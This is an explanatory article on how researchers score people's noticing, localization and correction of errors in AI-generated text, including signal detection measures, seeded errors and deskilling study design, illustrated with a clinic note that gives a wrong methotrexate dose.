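# Scoring whether people notice, locate and correct errors in AI output

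## Three outcomes that one score hides

People who use generative AI to write text, code and summaries have to check its output, and checking well takes more than one ability. Someone may sense that a text contains a mistake but be unable to find it, or find it but not know how to correct it. Researchers measure these abilities by giving people material with errors in it and recording what they do. Such tests can also help establish whether doctors, programmers and accountants lose skill now that they hand over to AI work they used to do themselves. The answer depends heavily on whether researchers count noticing, locating or correcting an error as a success.

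### One wrong dose, five reviewers

Imagine that an AI system drafts this note after a clinic visit:

> Mrs K., 67, attended for review of her rheumatoid arthritis. Her pain has eased since the spring. She takes methotrexate 15 mg once a day and folic acid 5 mg once a week. Her blood count and liver tests in March were normal. Her next review is in three months.

A doctor prescribed methotrexate once a week, but an AI-generated note lists it as daily. Taken daily at that strength, the drug can shut down a patient's bone marrow. The rest of the note is accurate. Five reviewers read it, each with access to the prescription.

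| Reviewer | Response | Noticing | Localization | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Signs the note off | no | no | no |
| Ben | Writes "something isn't right here" | yes | no | no |
| Carla | Underlines the methotrexate sentence and adds nothing | yes | yes | no |
| Dev | Underlines the sentence and changes the dose to 15 mg twice a week | yes | yes | no |
| Eve | Changes the dose to 15 mg once a week | yes | yes | yes |

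The number of reviewers who caught the error depends on what counts as catching it. Four of the five objected to the note, three pointed to the right sentence, two proposed a new dose, and one proposed the right dose. A hospital could report a catch rate of 80, 60, 40 or 20 percent from the same five people and defend each figure. The patient's prospects also differ a good deal among the four who objected. Ben's remark sends the note to a colleague, who may or may not find the fault. Dev's edit leaves Mrs K. with twice her proper dose, in a sentence that now looks as if a person has checked it.

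Noticing is judging that an output contains an error, without having to say where or what it is. This judgment is easy to collect, but people can easily get it right for the wrong reason. Ben would get credit even if his unease was about the folic acid. Localization is pointing to the part of the output that is wrong, at a stated level of detail, such as the sentence, the line of code or the exact span of words. Carla succeeds at the sentence level, but in a study that required the exact span, she would have to mark the words "once a day". Correction is replacing the faulty part with a version that is right and adds no new error. If Eve had restored the weekly dose but also changed the folic acid to 50 mg, she would have failed.

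The table omits explanation on purpose, because people can locate or correct an error without being able to explain it. Carla's underlining doesn't show whether she knew that arthritis patients take methotrexate weekly, noticed that the sentence didn't match the prescription, or just thought it read oddly. Eve can copy the weekly dose from the prescription without knowing what the drug does to bone marrow. Conversely, a reviewer could explain the dangers of daily methotrexate and still misremember the weekly dose. Explanation is worth scoring in a study of understanding. But if a study gives the localization point only to people who also explain the fault well, a low score could reflect trouble finding errors or trouble explaining them.

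### Stages of recovery in industry

Researchers split error handling into steps before generative AI existed. Much of this practice comes from safety research in factories and cockpits, where small failures happen constantly and operators usually stop them before anything breaks down. Van der Schaaf and Kanse (2000), in *Errors and error recovery*, argued that these recoveries are more than luck, that researchers can trace what makes them possible, and that designers should support recovery as well as try to prevent errors.

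Their model drew on earlier work, including Zapf and Reason's introduction to a 1994 journal issue on errors and error handling, and on incidents at a chemical plant. It has three stages. In detection, a person discovers or suspects that something has gone wrong, without knowing exactly what. In explanation, which they also call localisation, the person learns how and why the problem came about. In correction, the person works to resolve it.

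Their "localisation" requires more than localization as defined above, because it includes identifying the cause. An operator who has localised a fault in the plant can say that the pressure rose because a particular valve stuck, whereas Carla can say only which sentence is wrong. To match the operator, she would have to know how the AI system turned a weekly dose into a daily one, which a reviewer of AI text can rarely find out. Figures for the middle stage of an industrial study therefore measure something different from localization figures in a study of AI output, even where the label is the same.

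People also don't always go through the stages in order. Kanse's thesis, *Recovery uncovered* (2004), reports five studies in the chemical process industry, which used event reports, interviews, diaries and vignettes. Detection always came first, but explanation and countermeasures came in either order, one could be absent, and both could recur. For example, an air traffic controller who sees two aircraft converging will separate them at once and may learn the cause only afterwards, from the radio recording.

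Jambon (1998), in *Taxonomy for Human Error and System Fault Recovery from the Engineering Perspective*, divides error handling into four tasks (detection, explanation, planning a recovery and carrying it out) and notes that a software user who presses "undo" does not always need to understand the error. He also distinguishes two directions of recovery, which apply well to text. Backward recovery restores the state before the error, while forward recovery tries to reach the state the person originally wanted. A reviewer who deletes the methotrexate sentence has recovered backward, because the dangerous instruction is gone but the next doctor has no dose. Eve recovered forward, and only her response meets the definition of correction, though a hospital might well prefer a deletion to what Dev did.

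This research is of limited use for studying AI output because of how its cases are collected. For *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994), Sellen collected nearly 600 everyday slips and mistakes in a diary study and classified the ways people realised their own errors. A diary can include only errors that its writer eventually noticed. Near-miss reports have the same gap, because someone has to notice a failure to report it. Such collections are good evidence of how people notice errors, but they can't reliably show how often people miss them. Sellen's diarists also had an advantage that Ben and Carla lack. A person who puts salt in her coffee knows that she meant to add sugar, and can compare the result with that intention. A reviewer of an AI summary has no such intention to check against, so she has to compare the text with what she knows or with another document.

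### Stages of revision in writing

Research on how writers revise comes closer to the reviewer's task, because the writer is inspecting a text that someone else may have written. Flower, Hayes and colleagues (1986), in *Detection, Diagnosis, and the Strategies of Revision*, described a writer who reads a draft and detects that it falls short, then diagnoses the problem, then decides what to do about it. Detection can be as vague as a feeling that a paragraph doesn't work. Diagnosis means recognising a familiar kind of problem, such as a pronoun with no clear referent, and a writer who can do that often knows how to fix it too.

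The writer can then ignore the problem, put it off, look for more information, or change the text by revising or rewriting. Revising means using the diagnosis to alter the faulty sentence. Rewriting means abandoning the sentence and putting the intended meaning in new words, which requires no diagnosis.

Rewriting matters for scoring correction because a person who replaces a whole text can end up with a correct version without noticing any error. A sixth reviewer, who mistrusts AI drafts in general, might throw the note away and write a new one from the prescription and the test results. Mrs K. would get the right dose, but the reviewer would not have judged that the draft contained an error or pointed to anything in it. The three outcomes usually form a sequence, and in Kanse's industrial cases something had to alert the operator before recovery could begin. Later experiments on revision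 tested detection and correction separately, using texts into which the researchers had put errors.

### Seeded errors and clean items

That last device solves the problem of the diary. A seeded error is one that researchers put in the test material on purpose, so they know where it is and what the correct version is. To make the note about Mrs K., a researcher would take an accurate summary and change "week" to "day". The researcher can then compare what a reviewer underlines with the changed word, and the reviewer's corrected dose with the original. The count also includes errors that nobody noticed. If a test has twenty seeded errors and a reviewer points to twelve, her localization rate is 60 percent.

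If every note contained a seeded error, a reviewer could get credit for noticing all twenty errors by writing "something isn't right here" on each note. Clean items, which contain no errors, expose this strategy because each complaint about one is a false alarm. Researchers can use these false alarms to measure two things separately, how well a person distinguishes faulty notes from sound ones and how readily that person complains.

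Seeded errors and clean items both have drawbacks. Researchers choose which errors to seed, and a swapped word may be easier or harder to spot than the mistakes an AI system makes unprompted, such as a plausible finding from an examination that never took place. Clean items need careful checking too, because if one contains a real error, a reviewer who reports it will be recorded as raising a false alarm. A test in which half the notes are faulty may also make people more alert than they would be on a working day, when perhaps one note in fifty is bad.

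### What a deskilling study compares

Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person already had, and the worry is that relying on AI for a period causes it. To test for this, a study needs people who have used AI for some time, something to compare them with, and an unaided test, taken without AI help, to show what skill they still have.

A baseline, a comparison group and an unaided test each rule out a different mistake. Suppose a group of nurses has checked and signed AI-drafted notes for six months and now corrects 11 of 20 seeded errors. That score alone doesn't show whether their skill has declined, since they may never have done better. If they corrected 14 in a baseline test before the six months, they have dropped by three. But the later test may have been harder, or the nurses more tired, so the researchers also want a comparison group that kept writing its notes by hand and took both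 tests. If that group went from 14 to 13, the researchers can attribute a drop of two errors out of 20 to AI use, provided the groups were otherwise alike. The nurses must take the test unaided because a score obtained with the tool switched on would reflect the tool as well as the nurse. When the test measures how well nurses check AI output, the notes may come from an AI system, but the nurses must not have an AI that helps check them.

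Suppose that the nurses whose score fell from 14 to 11 had at first noticed 14 errors and corrected all of them. After six months they might still notice 14 but correct only 11, or they might notice only 11 and correct them all. A study that counts successful corrections would report the same loss in both cases, while a study that counts objections would report no loss in the first case and the full loss in the second. The remedies would also differ, because nurses who have forgotten doses need to relearn them, but a pharmacology course won't help nurses who have stopped looking closely.

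### Evaluating and editing as separate skills

Crowston and Bolici's *Deskilling and upskilling with generative AI systems* makes a similar division from the perspective of work organisation. In its model, a person assesses the task, writes a prompt, assesses the result, and then accepts it, edits it or asks for another. The model treats prompting, evaluating the output and editing it as distinct skills, each of which a worker may or may not develop and exhibit. Knowledge of the subject makes evaluation quicker and more accurate and lowers the risk of accepting a wrong result.

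They then sorted seven studies by what each system left for the person to do, which varied a good deal. In Noy and Zhang's writing experiment with 453 professionals, participants had to judge whether ChatGPT's text was good enough, but mostly used it with little or no editing. In a study of medical record coding by Wang and colleagues, the coders had to accept or reject each code, weeding out false suggestions, and possibly add others. In a telephone sales study by Jia and colleagues, the AI system made the opening call alone, and the sales agents neither evaluated nor edited its output.

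Crowston and Bolici use "deskilling" in another sense, to mean that a job comes to require less skill, whoever does it. They apply the term to a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer support agents got an AI assistant. Novices and low-skilled agents improved by 34 percent, while the most experienced gained very little. The novices got better at their work and nobody lost an ability, so evidence that AI has made a job easier does not show that people have become worse at doing it without AI. Crowston and Bolici also describe a case, from Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, in which people did lose a skill. A company had relied on highly automated accounting software, and its accountants could no longer carry out one of the accounting processes without it. When the company moved to a less automated package, disruption followed. An unaided test would detect this kind of deskilling.

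Crowston and Bolici proposed the model on the basis of a handful of studies and did not test it. They looked for studies in which better prompting and evaluation gave experienced workers an advantage and found none. Their "evaluation" is also coarser than the categories in the table above, since it covers both Ben's unease and Carla's underlining. Still, separating evaluation from editing matters for anyone who hopes to infer people's skill from usage logs. Crowston and Bolici cite observations by Mozannar and colleagues of programmers using Copilot, which suggests code as they type. The programmers spent over 20 percent of their time thinking about or verifying suggestions and about 10 percent editing them. They often accepted a suggestion so that they could examine and change it afterwards, whether or not they believed it was correct. Scoring each accepted faulty suggestion as a missed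 error would therefore count some of these programmers as failing to notice mistakes that they were about to fix.

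## Scoring noticing

When a test mixes faulty and clean notes, a reviewer's judgement of each note has four possible outcomes. Reporting an error in a faulty note is a hit, and passing the note is a miss. Reporting an error in a clean note is a false alarm, and passing it is a correct rejection. Two rates summarise the four counts. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty notes reported as faulty, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of clean notes reported as faulty.

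Without clean items, a hit rate can mislead even when nobody sets out to object to everything, as Baker and Anderson found in *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing* (1981). They gave college students short history passages, some of which contradicted themselves, and asked which sentence, if any, was inconsistent. The students picked the right sentence in 66 percent of passages with a contradictory main idea and 62 percent of those with a contradictory detail. In a follow-up, 36 students at another university also had to underline the inconsistent words and explain the problem. They did about as well on the faulty passages, at 74 and 61 percent, but correctly found nothing wrong with only 27 percent of the sound passages, compared with 68 percent for the first group.

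Without the sound passages, the second group would have looked slightly better than the first. Baker and Anderson suggested that having to write an explanation made the students read more strictly, though the groups also came from different universities. Some of the false alarms were reasonable objections. Several students objected to the statement that Moslem society had no serfs or poor peasants, which the researchers had left in the "sound" version.

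### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists worked out in the 1950s for radar and hearing, combines the two rates into a measure of ability and a measure of caution. Its standard model assumes that every note raises some doubt in the reviewer. Faulty notes raise more doubt on average, but the amounts overlap because some clean notes are oddly worded and some faulty ones read smoothly. The reviewer objects when her doubt passes a certain level.

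Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average doubt that faulty and clean notes produce, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is the level of doubt at which she objects, measured from the point halfway between those averages. The formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard normal curve with that proportion of the area below it, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84. A c of 0 means the reviewer favours neither answer. A positive c means she needs more evidence before she objects, and a negative c means she objects readily.

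Suppose a reviewer judges 100 faulty notes and 100 clean ones before she starts working with AI. She objects to 80 of the faulty notes and 20 of the clean ones. Her d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84), or 1.68, and her c is 0. After six months with AI, she takes a similar test and objects to 60 of the faulty notes and 8 of the clean ones. Since z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.08) is −1.41, her d′ is now 1.66 and her c is 0.58. She reports a quarter fewer errors because she has become more reluctant to object, though she can still tell faulty notes from clean ones about as well as before.

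A colleague who started with the same scores also falls to 60 hits, but still objects to 20 clean notes. His d′ has dropped to about 1.10, so he has lost sensitivity.

| | H | F | d′ (approx.) | c (approx.) | Correct judgments out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, before AI use | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 | 160 |
| Reviewer, after | 0.60 | 0.08 | 1.66 | 0.58 | 152 |
| Colleague, after | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.29 | 140 |

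The percentage of correct judgments would mislead here, because it falls for the reviewer too, from 80 to 76. The colleague's c rises because faulty notes now raise less doubt in him, which moves the halfway point from which c is measured. He hasn't become more cautious about clean notes, since he objects to them exactly as often as before.

Both let through twenty more faulty notes in every hundred, so their patients are equally exposed, but the remedies differ. The philosopher Matthias Michel explains that criterion setting is flexible, so people rewarded for hits should answer "present" readily, while people told to avoid false alarms should require strong evidence. A hospital might therefore recover the reviewer's lost hits by telling her that missed errors are worse than needless queries. The same instruction would make her colleague object more often, but many of his extra objections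 would be to clean notes. The rarity of errors in daily work can also shift the criterion, and so may a rule that people must correct whatever they report.

These estimates are noisy when tests are short. With 20 faulty and 20 clean notes, the standard error of one person's d′ in the "before" condition is about 0.45. The colleague's apparent loss of about 0.6 would then be no larger than its standard error. A study of that size is enough to compare group averages but not to diagnose individuals. Short tests also produce hit rates of 100 percent or false-alarm rates of zero, which make z infinite. Researchers usually avoid this by adding half a response to each count before calculating d′.

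### Confidence ratings and the ROC curve

Yes-or-no answers give one hit rate and one false-alarm rate per person. Researchers can learn more from the same notes by asking for a rating, say from 1 ("sure this is sound") to 6 ("sure this contains an error"). They can then count only the 6s as reports, then the 5s and 6s, then everything from 4 up, and so on. Each cutoff gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, as if the same person had taken the test with a different criterion.

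Plotting the pairs gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with false alarms on the horizontal axis and hits on the vertical. Someone who guesses stays on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, and a better judge's curve bows further towards the top left corner. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty note gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. In the example, the reviewer's area would be about 0.88 both before and after AI use, because she has moved along the same curve. The colleague's would fall from 0.88 to 0.78.

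Ratings also help to check the model behind d′. An older model assumes that a person either detects an error or guesses, and that any error reported in a clean item is a guess. Under that model, the share of errors detected is (H − F) / (1 − F). The cautious reviewer's score would then fall from 0.75 to 0.57, so the same answers would count as a substantial loss of ability. The older model predicts a straight line, while the model behind d′ predicts a bowed curve. A deskilling study that relies on unchanged d′ to rule out a loss should therefore collect ratings and show the curve.

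### Asking people and waiting for them to speak

All of this assumes that somebody asks people whether the output contains an error. A nurse who signs an AI-drafted note usually gets no such prompt and has to raise any error herself. Researchers can imitate this by giving people a task and recording whether they mention an error, but when someone doesn't mention one, it is hard to tell why.

Reading researchers of the 1970s and 1980s met this difficulty with a method they called the error detection paradigm. They planted an error in a passage and took a reader's failure to mention it as a sign that she wasn't monitoring her understanding. Winograd and Johnston (1980), in *Comprehension Monitoring and the Error Detection Paradigm*, tried the method on twenty sixth-grade pupils and came away uneasy about it. Each child read four short paragraphs about a circus or a church, each with one sentence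 that didn't belong. For example, the sentence "My mother's best dish fell off the dinner table and broke" appeared in the middle of a paragraph about a circus outing.

If a child said nothing about the odd sentence while reading, the experimenter asked a series of questions, starting with "Any comments?" and "Did everything make sense?" and later including "Are there any sentences that don't fit?" Children mentioned the odd sentence without prompting in 41 percent of readings, and the first four questions raised the total to 73 percent. The blunt question about sentences that don't fit, asked near the end, worked in five of the 22 cases in which the child had not yet mentioned the sentence. The measured noticing rate therefore depends on how hard the experimenter presses. Every paragraph contained an anomaly, so the study could not show how many children would have named a harmless sentence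 if pressed in the same way.

Winograd and Johnston's main criticism was that nobody could tell whether the silent children had missed the error or just not mentioned it. They listed a dozen possible explanations. For example, readers may not believe that printed texts contain errors, may expect a later sentence to clear up the problem, may infer something that resolves it, or may hesitate to criticise the experimenter. Most of the explanations clearly apply to people checking AI output too. A doctor who sees an unfamiliar dose in an AI draft may assume the system had access to a newer prescription.

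Readers also read for different purposes. Some adults in an earlier study by Baker passed over an error because they were reading for the main ideas and felt that they had understood them. The error itself can also be flawed. In one of the four stories, children decided that the teacher in the odd sentence was at Sunday school, so the sentence made sense to them. When Winograd and Johnston left that story out, the share of readers who caught every anomaly rose from 56 to 88 percent among good readers and from 18 to 45 percent among poor readers. Their last two complaints were that the questions annoyed some children and may have taught others what to look for, and that the method relied on people's accounts of their own thinking.

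Clean items and signal detection measures address only some of these criticisms. A general reluctance to criticise lowers false alarms as well as hits, so it affects c much more than d′. But a reader who notices an error and explains it away loses a hit without losing a false alarm, so her d′ falls even though she noticed the error. The same happens to a child who thinks of Sunday school. Winograd and Johnston concluded that the paradigm works best as a test of whether readers can openly report an error. That is a fair test for people whose job is to check AI output, since a patient gains nothing from a doubt that a nurse keeps to herself, but a low score is a poor basis for saying that the nurse has lost the ability to notice errors.

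Slow reading may reveal that a group notices errors without researchers having to ask, but it can't replace each person's score. In Baker and Anderson's main experiment, 90 students read on a computer that displayed one sentence at a time and recorded how long each stayed on the screen. When the opening sentence of a paragraph contradicted the rest, students spent 10.7 seconds on the next sentence, compared with 7.4 seconds in the consistent version, and went back to reread more often. But students who slowed down were no more likely than others to pick out the faulty sentence afterwards.

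The same experiment tested whether a warning helps. Half the students knew beforehand that some paragraphs contained contradictions, and they did no better than the rest on any measure. Baker and Anderson suspected that both groups were already reading carefully because they expected questions. Winograd and Johnston noted that readers in other studies caught more errors when they were explicitly told to look for them. A warning probably matters more to a clinician skimming her fortieth note of the day than to a student about to take a test.

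Asking people only afterwards whether they noticed an error has its own bias. Psychologists who study inattentional blindness, the failure to see an unexpected object while attending to something else, often ask people at the end whether they noticed anything unusual. In one experiment in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, 107 of 374 people said they had not. A peer reviewer of that paper concluded that such yes-or-no questions may overstate the rate of not noticing by up to about 8 percent.

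A study of deskilling can measure both unprompted and prompted detection of errors if the unprompted part comes first. Participants work through some notes as they normally would, with no mention of errors, and the researchers count the objections they volunteer. The researchers then give them a fresh set and ask whether each note contains an error. The order can't be reversed, because people who have answered that question forty times will go on looking for errors. Both sets need to include notes without errors. Someone who volunteers fewer objections after six months with AI, but does as well as before when asked, can probably still find errors but no longer looks for them habitually.

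### Sensing an error without placing it

Ben wrote "something isn't right here" on Mrs K.'s note and got credit only for noticing. If people can sense an error that they can't find, a study that counts only located errors will miss part of what they know. But Ben may simply have a loose criterion, meaning that he objects on slight evidence. Psychologists have argued over these two explanations in experiments on vision.

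Rensink (2004), in *Visual Sensing Without Seeing*, used a task in which people often miss large changes. Two versions of a photograph alternated on a screen, with a brief grey field between them. Each of the forty observers had 42 trials in which one object appeared, vanished, moved or changed colour, and 6 with no change. They pressed a key when they felt that something was changing and again when they could see what it was. Rensink counted a trial as sensing if the presses were at least one second apart. He classed observers who sensed a change on fewer than 5 percent of trials as "only-see", and divided the rest according to their false alarms. Nineteen observers were "only-see", nine were apparently guessing, and twelve, or 30 percent, were "can-sense".

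The twelve observers reported sensing on 82 of their 504 change trials, for an average of 2.35 seconds before they saw the change. Their false-alarm rate was 16.7 percent, almost the same as the "only-see" group's 15.8 percent. Excluding trials on which they saw the change straight away, Rensink put their hit rate for sensing at 88 percent and their d′ at 2.1 or more. He rejected the idea that sensing is just seeing with a lower threshold. A lower threshold should make sensing come early, but the first press came later on average on sensing trials than on trials where people saw the change straight away. After sensing a change, observers also took about as long to find it as if the trial had started over. He concluded that sensing and seeing rest on different mechanisms and called sensing "mindsight".

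Simons, Nevarez and Boot (2005), in *Visual Sensing Is Seeing*, offered a more ordinary explanation, that some people press the first key when they suspect a change and then wait to verify it. Howe and Webb (2014), in *Detecting Unidentified Changes*, point out that a change in Rensink's display took 1.28 seconds to recur in the same direction, so anyone who waited to see it again would exceed the 1-second cut-off. When Simons and colleagues repeated the experiment and raised the cut-off to 1.5 seconds, more than 80 percent of the "can-sense" observers were reclassified as "only-see". Rensink's classification was fragile because three slow trials out of 42 were enough to put a person over his 5 percent limit.

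The other part of the case was false alarms in the replication, which included more trials without a change. According to the blog post *Mindsight Reconsidered* (2006), the "can-sense" group's false-alarm rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than the other group's. Mind Hacks' *Another look at mindsight* (2005) describes such people as "trigger-happy" about sensing and very cautious about seeing. In signal detection terms, they judge the same evidence by a loose criterion for sensing and a strict one for seeing.

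Simons and colleagues have the stronger evidence on false alarms. Rensink had only six no-change trials per observer, so one false alarm moved a person's rate by 17 percentage points, and he had told observers that every trial would contain a change. The high d′ for sensing doesn't support his case either, because a person with a loose criterion also does far better than chance. However, 17 of the 82 sensing trials lasted five seconds or longer, which is a long time to wait for a change that recurs every 1.28 seconds. The two sides later co-wrote a review of the field and still disagreed about mindsight.

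### Correcting for guesses

Howe and Webb designed a test that removes the chance to verify. Observers saw two photographs of the same woman, once each, and said whether anything had changed. If they said yes, they picked the change from a list of nine, such as earrings, hat or lipstick. Of the 140 trials, 100 contained a change. Howe and Webb were interested in the trials on which an observer rightly reported a change but picked the wrong one.

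Some of those trials come from guessing, and the no-change trials show how many to expect. Suppose that a person who has seen no change still says "yes" with probability P, which is her false-alarm rate. Of A trials with a change, she says "yes" on Y and "no" on A − Y. The "no" answers make up a share 1 − P of the trials on which she saw nothing, so there were (A − Y) / (1 − P) such trials. She guessed "yes" on a share P of these, and then picked the wrong item with probability Q, which is 8/9 for a list of nine. The expected number of wrong picks is therefore:

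Q × P × (A − Y) / (1 − P)

Howe and Webb ran this test in four experiments with ten observers each. In the second, they turned the photographs upside down. The third used thirty red or green disks, and three disks of one colour switched to the other. In the fourth, two rectangles swapped their red and green halves, so the overall amount of each colour stayed the same. The table gives the average number of trials, out of the 100 that contained a change.

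| Experiment (Howe and Webb) | Reported a change | Also identified it | Reported but not identified | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 73.0 | 60.0 | 13.0 | 8.7 |
| Inverted photographs | 67.6 | 47.2 | 20.4 | 10.9 |
| Disks, colour balance changes | 88.7 | 64.2 | 24.5 | 3.2 |
| Rectangles, colour balance constant | 56.5 | 45.3 | 11.2 | 7.6 |

The excess was significant in the first three experiments but not in the fourth. Howe and Webb explain this excess by saying that observers kept track of the scene as a whole, and could tell that it had become redder without knowing which disks had changed. This ability largely disappeared when the balance of colours stayed constant. The samples were small, and the experiments did not measure how closely observers could locate a change they failed to identify. Observers might have known which side of the screen it was on.

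Later experiments with brain recordings have not settled whether people can sense a change without locating it. In *An EEG study of detection without localisation in change blindness*, Scrivener, Malik and colleagues (2019) showed twenty people arrays of coloured squares and asked whether a square had changed, in which quarter of the screen, and how certain they were. The researchers concluded that people can sense a change without knowing where it is, partly because response times on such trials differed from those on false alarms once certainty was taken into account. A related study, *Sensing and seeing associated with overlapping occipitoparietal activation in simultaneous EEG-fMRI*, found that people who raised more false alarms did not report more changes they couldn't locate. This is evidence against the explanation that such reports come from a readiness to report changes on weak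 evidence, but an earlier experiment had found the opposite, according to the paper's discussion.

### A test for AI output

Readers can also detect an error in a text without being able to locate it. Suppose an AI system summarises an expense claim and the listed items come to £40 less than the total. A reviewer who adds them up knows for certain that something is wrong but can't tell which figure to change. With Mrs K.'s daily methotrexate, by contrast, the error is in one sentence, so a reader who recognises it knows where it is. Proofreaders also report a vaguer feeling that something is wrong. A commenter on the Mind Hacks post recalled knowing, when tired, that a few lines contained an error and then having to scan them word by word to find it. This is only suggestive, because people tend to remember the hunches that proved right and forget the lines that turned out to be fine.

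An experiment could adapt Howe and Webb's method to decide between the explanations. A reviewer reads each note once, the note disappears, and she says whether it contained an error and how sure she is. The note then reappears, and if she said yes, she must choose one sentence, guessing if necessary. Half the notes contain no errors. The rest contain either a local error, such as a wrong dose, or a mismatch like the one in the expense claim.

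The cautious reviewer from the worked example objected to 60 of 100 faulty notes and to 8 percent of the clean ones. If each note has five sentences, a guess misses the error four times in five, so the formula predicts about 3 wrongly placed objections (0.8 × 0.08 × 40 / 0.92). If she misplaced 12, guessing would not explain about 9 of them.

Those 9 would not yet prove that sensing is a separate state. They could also occur if every sentence raises some doubt and she objects when the most doubtful one passes her criterion. Sometimes a harmless sentence will raise more doubt than the faulty one, and she will object to the right note for the wrong reason. The researchers can use her ratings to distinguish these accounts. If her noticing depends on doubt about particular sentences, the objections she is surest of should be the most accurate in locating the error, and mislocated ones should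 become rarer when the researchers penalise false alarms. If she can sense an error in the text as a whole, she should sometimes object confidently but point to the wrong place, and she should continue to do so under the penalty. The expense claims ought to produce that second pattern, so the researchers can use them to check whether the test detects it. Ben's remark raises the question of whether wrong doses produce it too.

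## Scoring localization

Once a reviewer has objected to a note, researchers can ask her to point to the error. They then need a rule for deciding whether she pointed to the right place. The rule has to state how much text counts as one place and how much credit a near miss gets. Different rules can give the same answers very different scores.

### Choosing the grain

Grain is the size of the unit that a person has to pick. When the unit is a whole document, localization is the same as noticing, because a reviewer who picks the faulty document out of a batch has only said that it contains an error. Finer grains include the sentence, the line and the span. Researchers have used the sentence to score doctors on clinical notes.

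Reviewers are less likely to locate an error by luck when they must mark it more precisely. The note about Mrs K. has five sentences, so a reviewer who picks one at random is right 20 percent of the time. Its 50 words can form 1,275 different spans (50 × 51 / 2), so a random guess would almost never match "once a day" exactly.

Scoring smaller spans of text also requires more precision from the reviewer, and some of that precision is irrelevant to whether they found the error. The researcher changed the word "day", and a reviewer who marks only that word has found the error as surely as one who marks "once a day". An exact-match rule would count one of them as wrong. Scoring by sentence can be too coarse, however. Mrs K.'s methotrexate and folic acid doses are in the same sentence, so a reviewer who wrongly objects to the folic acid would underline the right sentence and get credit.

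Sentences are a sensible default unit for scoring prose, and lines for scoring code, because people rarely disagree about where they begin and end. Researchers who collect spans can still score them by sentence afterwards, but they can't recover spans if participants only underlined whole sentences.

### Correcting for lucky hits

Suppose that each note has ten sentences, and that a reviewer has to pick one sentence whenever she notices an error. She picks the right one 55 percent of the time. The usual correction assumes that she either knows where the error is or guesses blindly. If she knows the place for a share k of the errors, and there are n sentences, her observed score p will be:

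p = k + (1 − k) / n

Solving for k gives the corrected score:

k = (p − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

For this reviewer, that is (0.55 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.50. She knew where half the errors were, and lucky guesses on the other half added five percentage points. With five-sentence notes, the same knowledge would have given her a raw score of 60 percent, so researchers can't compare raw scores from notes of different lengths.

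The correction works only if everyone picks exactly one sentence. A reviewer who underlines three of the ten sentences has a 30 percent chance of including the faulty one by luck, and reviewers who are allowed to leave the question blank will guess less often than assumed in the formula.

Even with one forced choice, people seldom guess at random. Someone with no idea where the error is will probably skip "Her pain has eased since the spring" and choose a sentence with a number in it. If our reviewer could narrow each error she couldn't place to five sentences, her raw score would be 60 percent and her corrected score 0.56, although she knew exactly where only half of the errors were. Researchers can measure how often such guesses succeed by giving other readers the original, correct notes, telling them that each contains an error, and counting how often they choose the sentence where the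 error will be seeded.

The correction also doesn't account for longer texts being harder to search. In *Detection of noisy visual targets*, Swensson and Judy (1981) tested observers who looked for a target in two, four or eight possible positions. From each observer's d′ for a target in a known position, Swensson and Judy could predict both detection and localization. Their model, which also works for text, assumes that every position looks suspicious to some degree and that the observer picks the most suspicious one. Each extra position adds another chance that a harmless one will look the most suspicious.

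Suppose a reader's d′ for telling a faulty sentence from a sound one is 2. If the model holds, she will pick out the faulty sentence about 92 percent of the time in a text of two sentences, 79 percent in a text of five and 67 percent in a text of ten. Correcting for guessing turns these figures into 0.84, 0.73 and 0.64, so her score still falls by 0.20 between the shortest and longest texts, even though her ability to judge a sentence hasn't changed. A deskilling study should therefore use notes of the same length in its baseline and final tests.

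### Near misses

Researchers who score spans often give partial credit for overlap. *Large Language Models as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to compare AI models' error marks with people's. It works just as well for comparing a reviewer's marks with a list of seeded errors. Precision is the share of each marked span that lies inside the best-matching true error span, averaged over all the marks. Recall is the share of each true span that the best-matching mark covers, averaged over all the errors. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

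The table shows scores for four possible marks on Mrs K.'s note, assuming the answer key gives the error as "once a day". Character counts include spaces.

| Reviewer marks | Characters | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "once a day" | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "15 mg once a day" | 16 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| "day" | 3 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| The whole sentence | 72 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.24 |

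All four marks contain the word that the researcher changed, yet their F1 scores range from 0.24 to 1.00. Overlap scores therefore depend partly on how much text people tend to underline. This matters less in a before-and-after comparison of one group, as long as the group's underlining habits don't change.

F1 also doesn't work on clean items, which have no true span to overlap. When at least one side has marked nothing in a text, Kasner and colleagues use 1 / (1 + m), where m is the number of marks from the other side. A reviewer who leaves a clean note alone scores 1, and one who marks three things in it scores 0.25. They also report gamma, which aligns two sets of marks as well as possible and compares the remaining disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. A gamma of 1 means perfect alignment, and 0 means no better than chance.

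The results of one study are a good argument for seeding errors instead of using other people's marks as the answer key. The researchers used a qualification task to choose the best 50 of 230 crowdworkers, then had them mark errors in weather forecasts, product descriptions and football reports. Average F1 between pairs of workers was only 0.21, and 0.13 when the type of error also had to match. When the researchers checked 108 of the workers' marks by hand, they judged 45.3 percent correct.

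Researchers scoring the marks radiologists make on images usually allow some distance between a mark and the true location of the abnormality. *Spatial localization accuracy of radiologists in free-response studies* (2007) describes the common method, in which every mark within an "acceptance radius" of the lesion's centre counts as a hit. *Artificial intelligence software to detect small hepatic lesions on hepatobiliary-phase images* accepted a mark if it was within three-quarters of the lesion's diameter from the centre and no more than 3 mm away.

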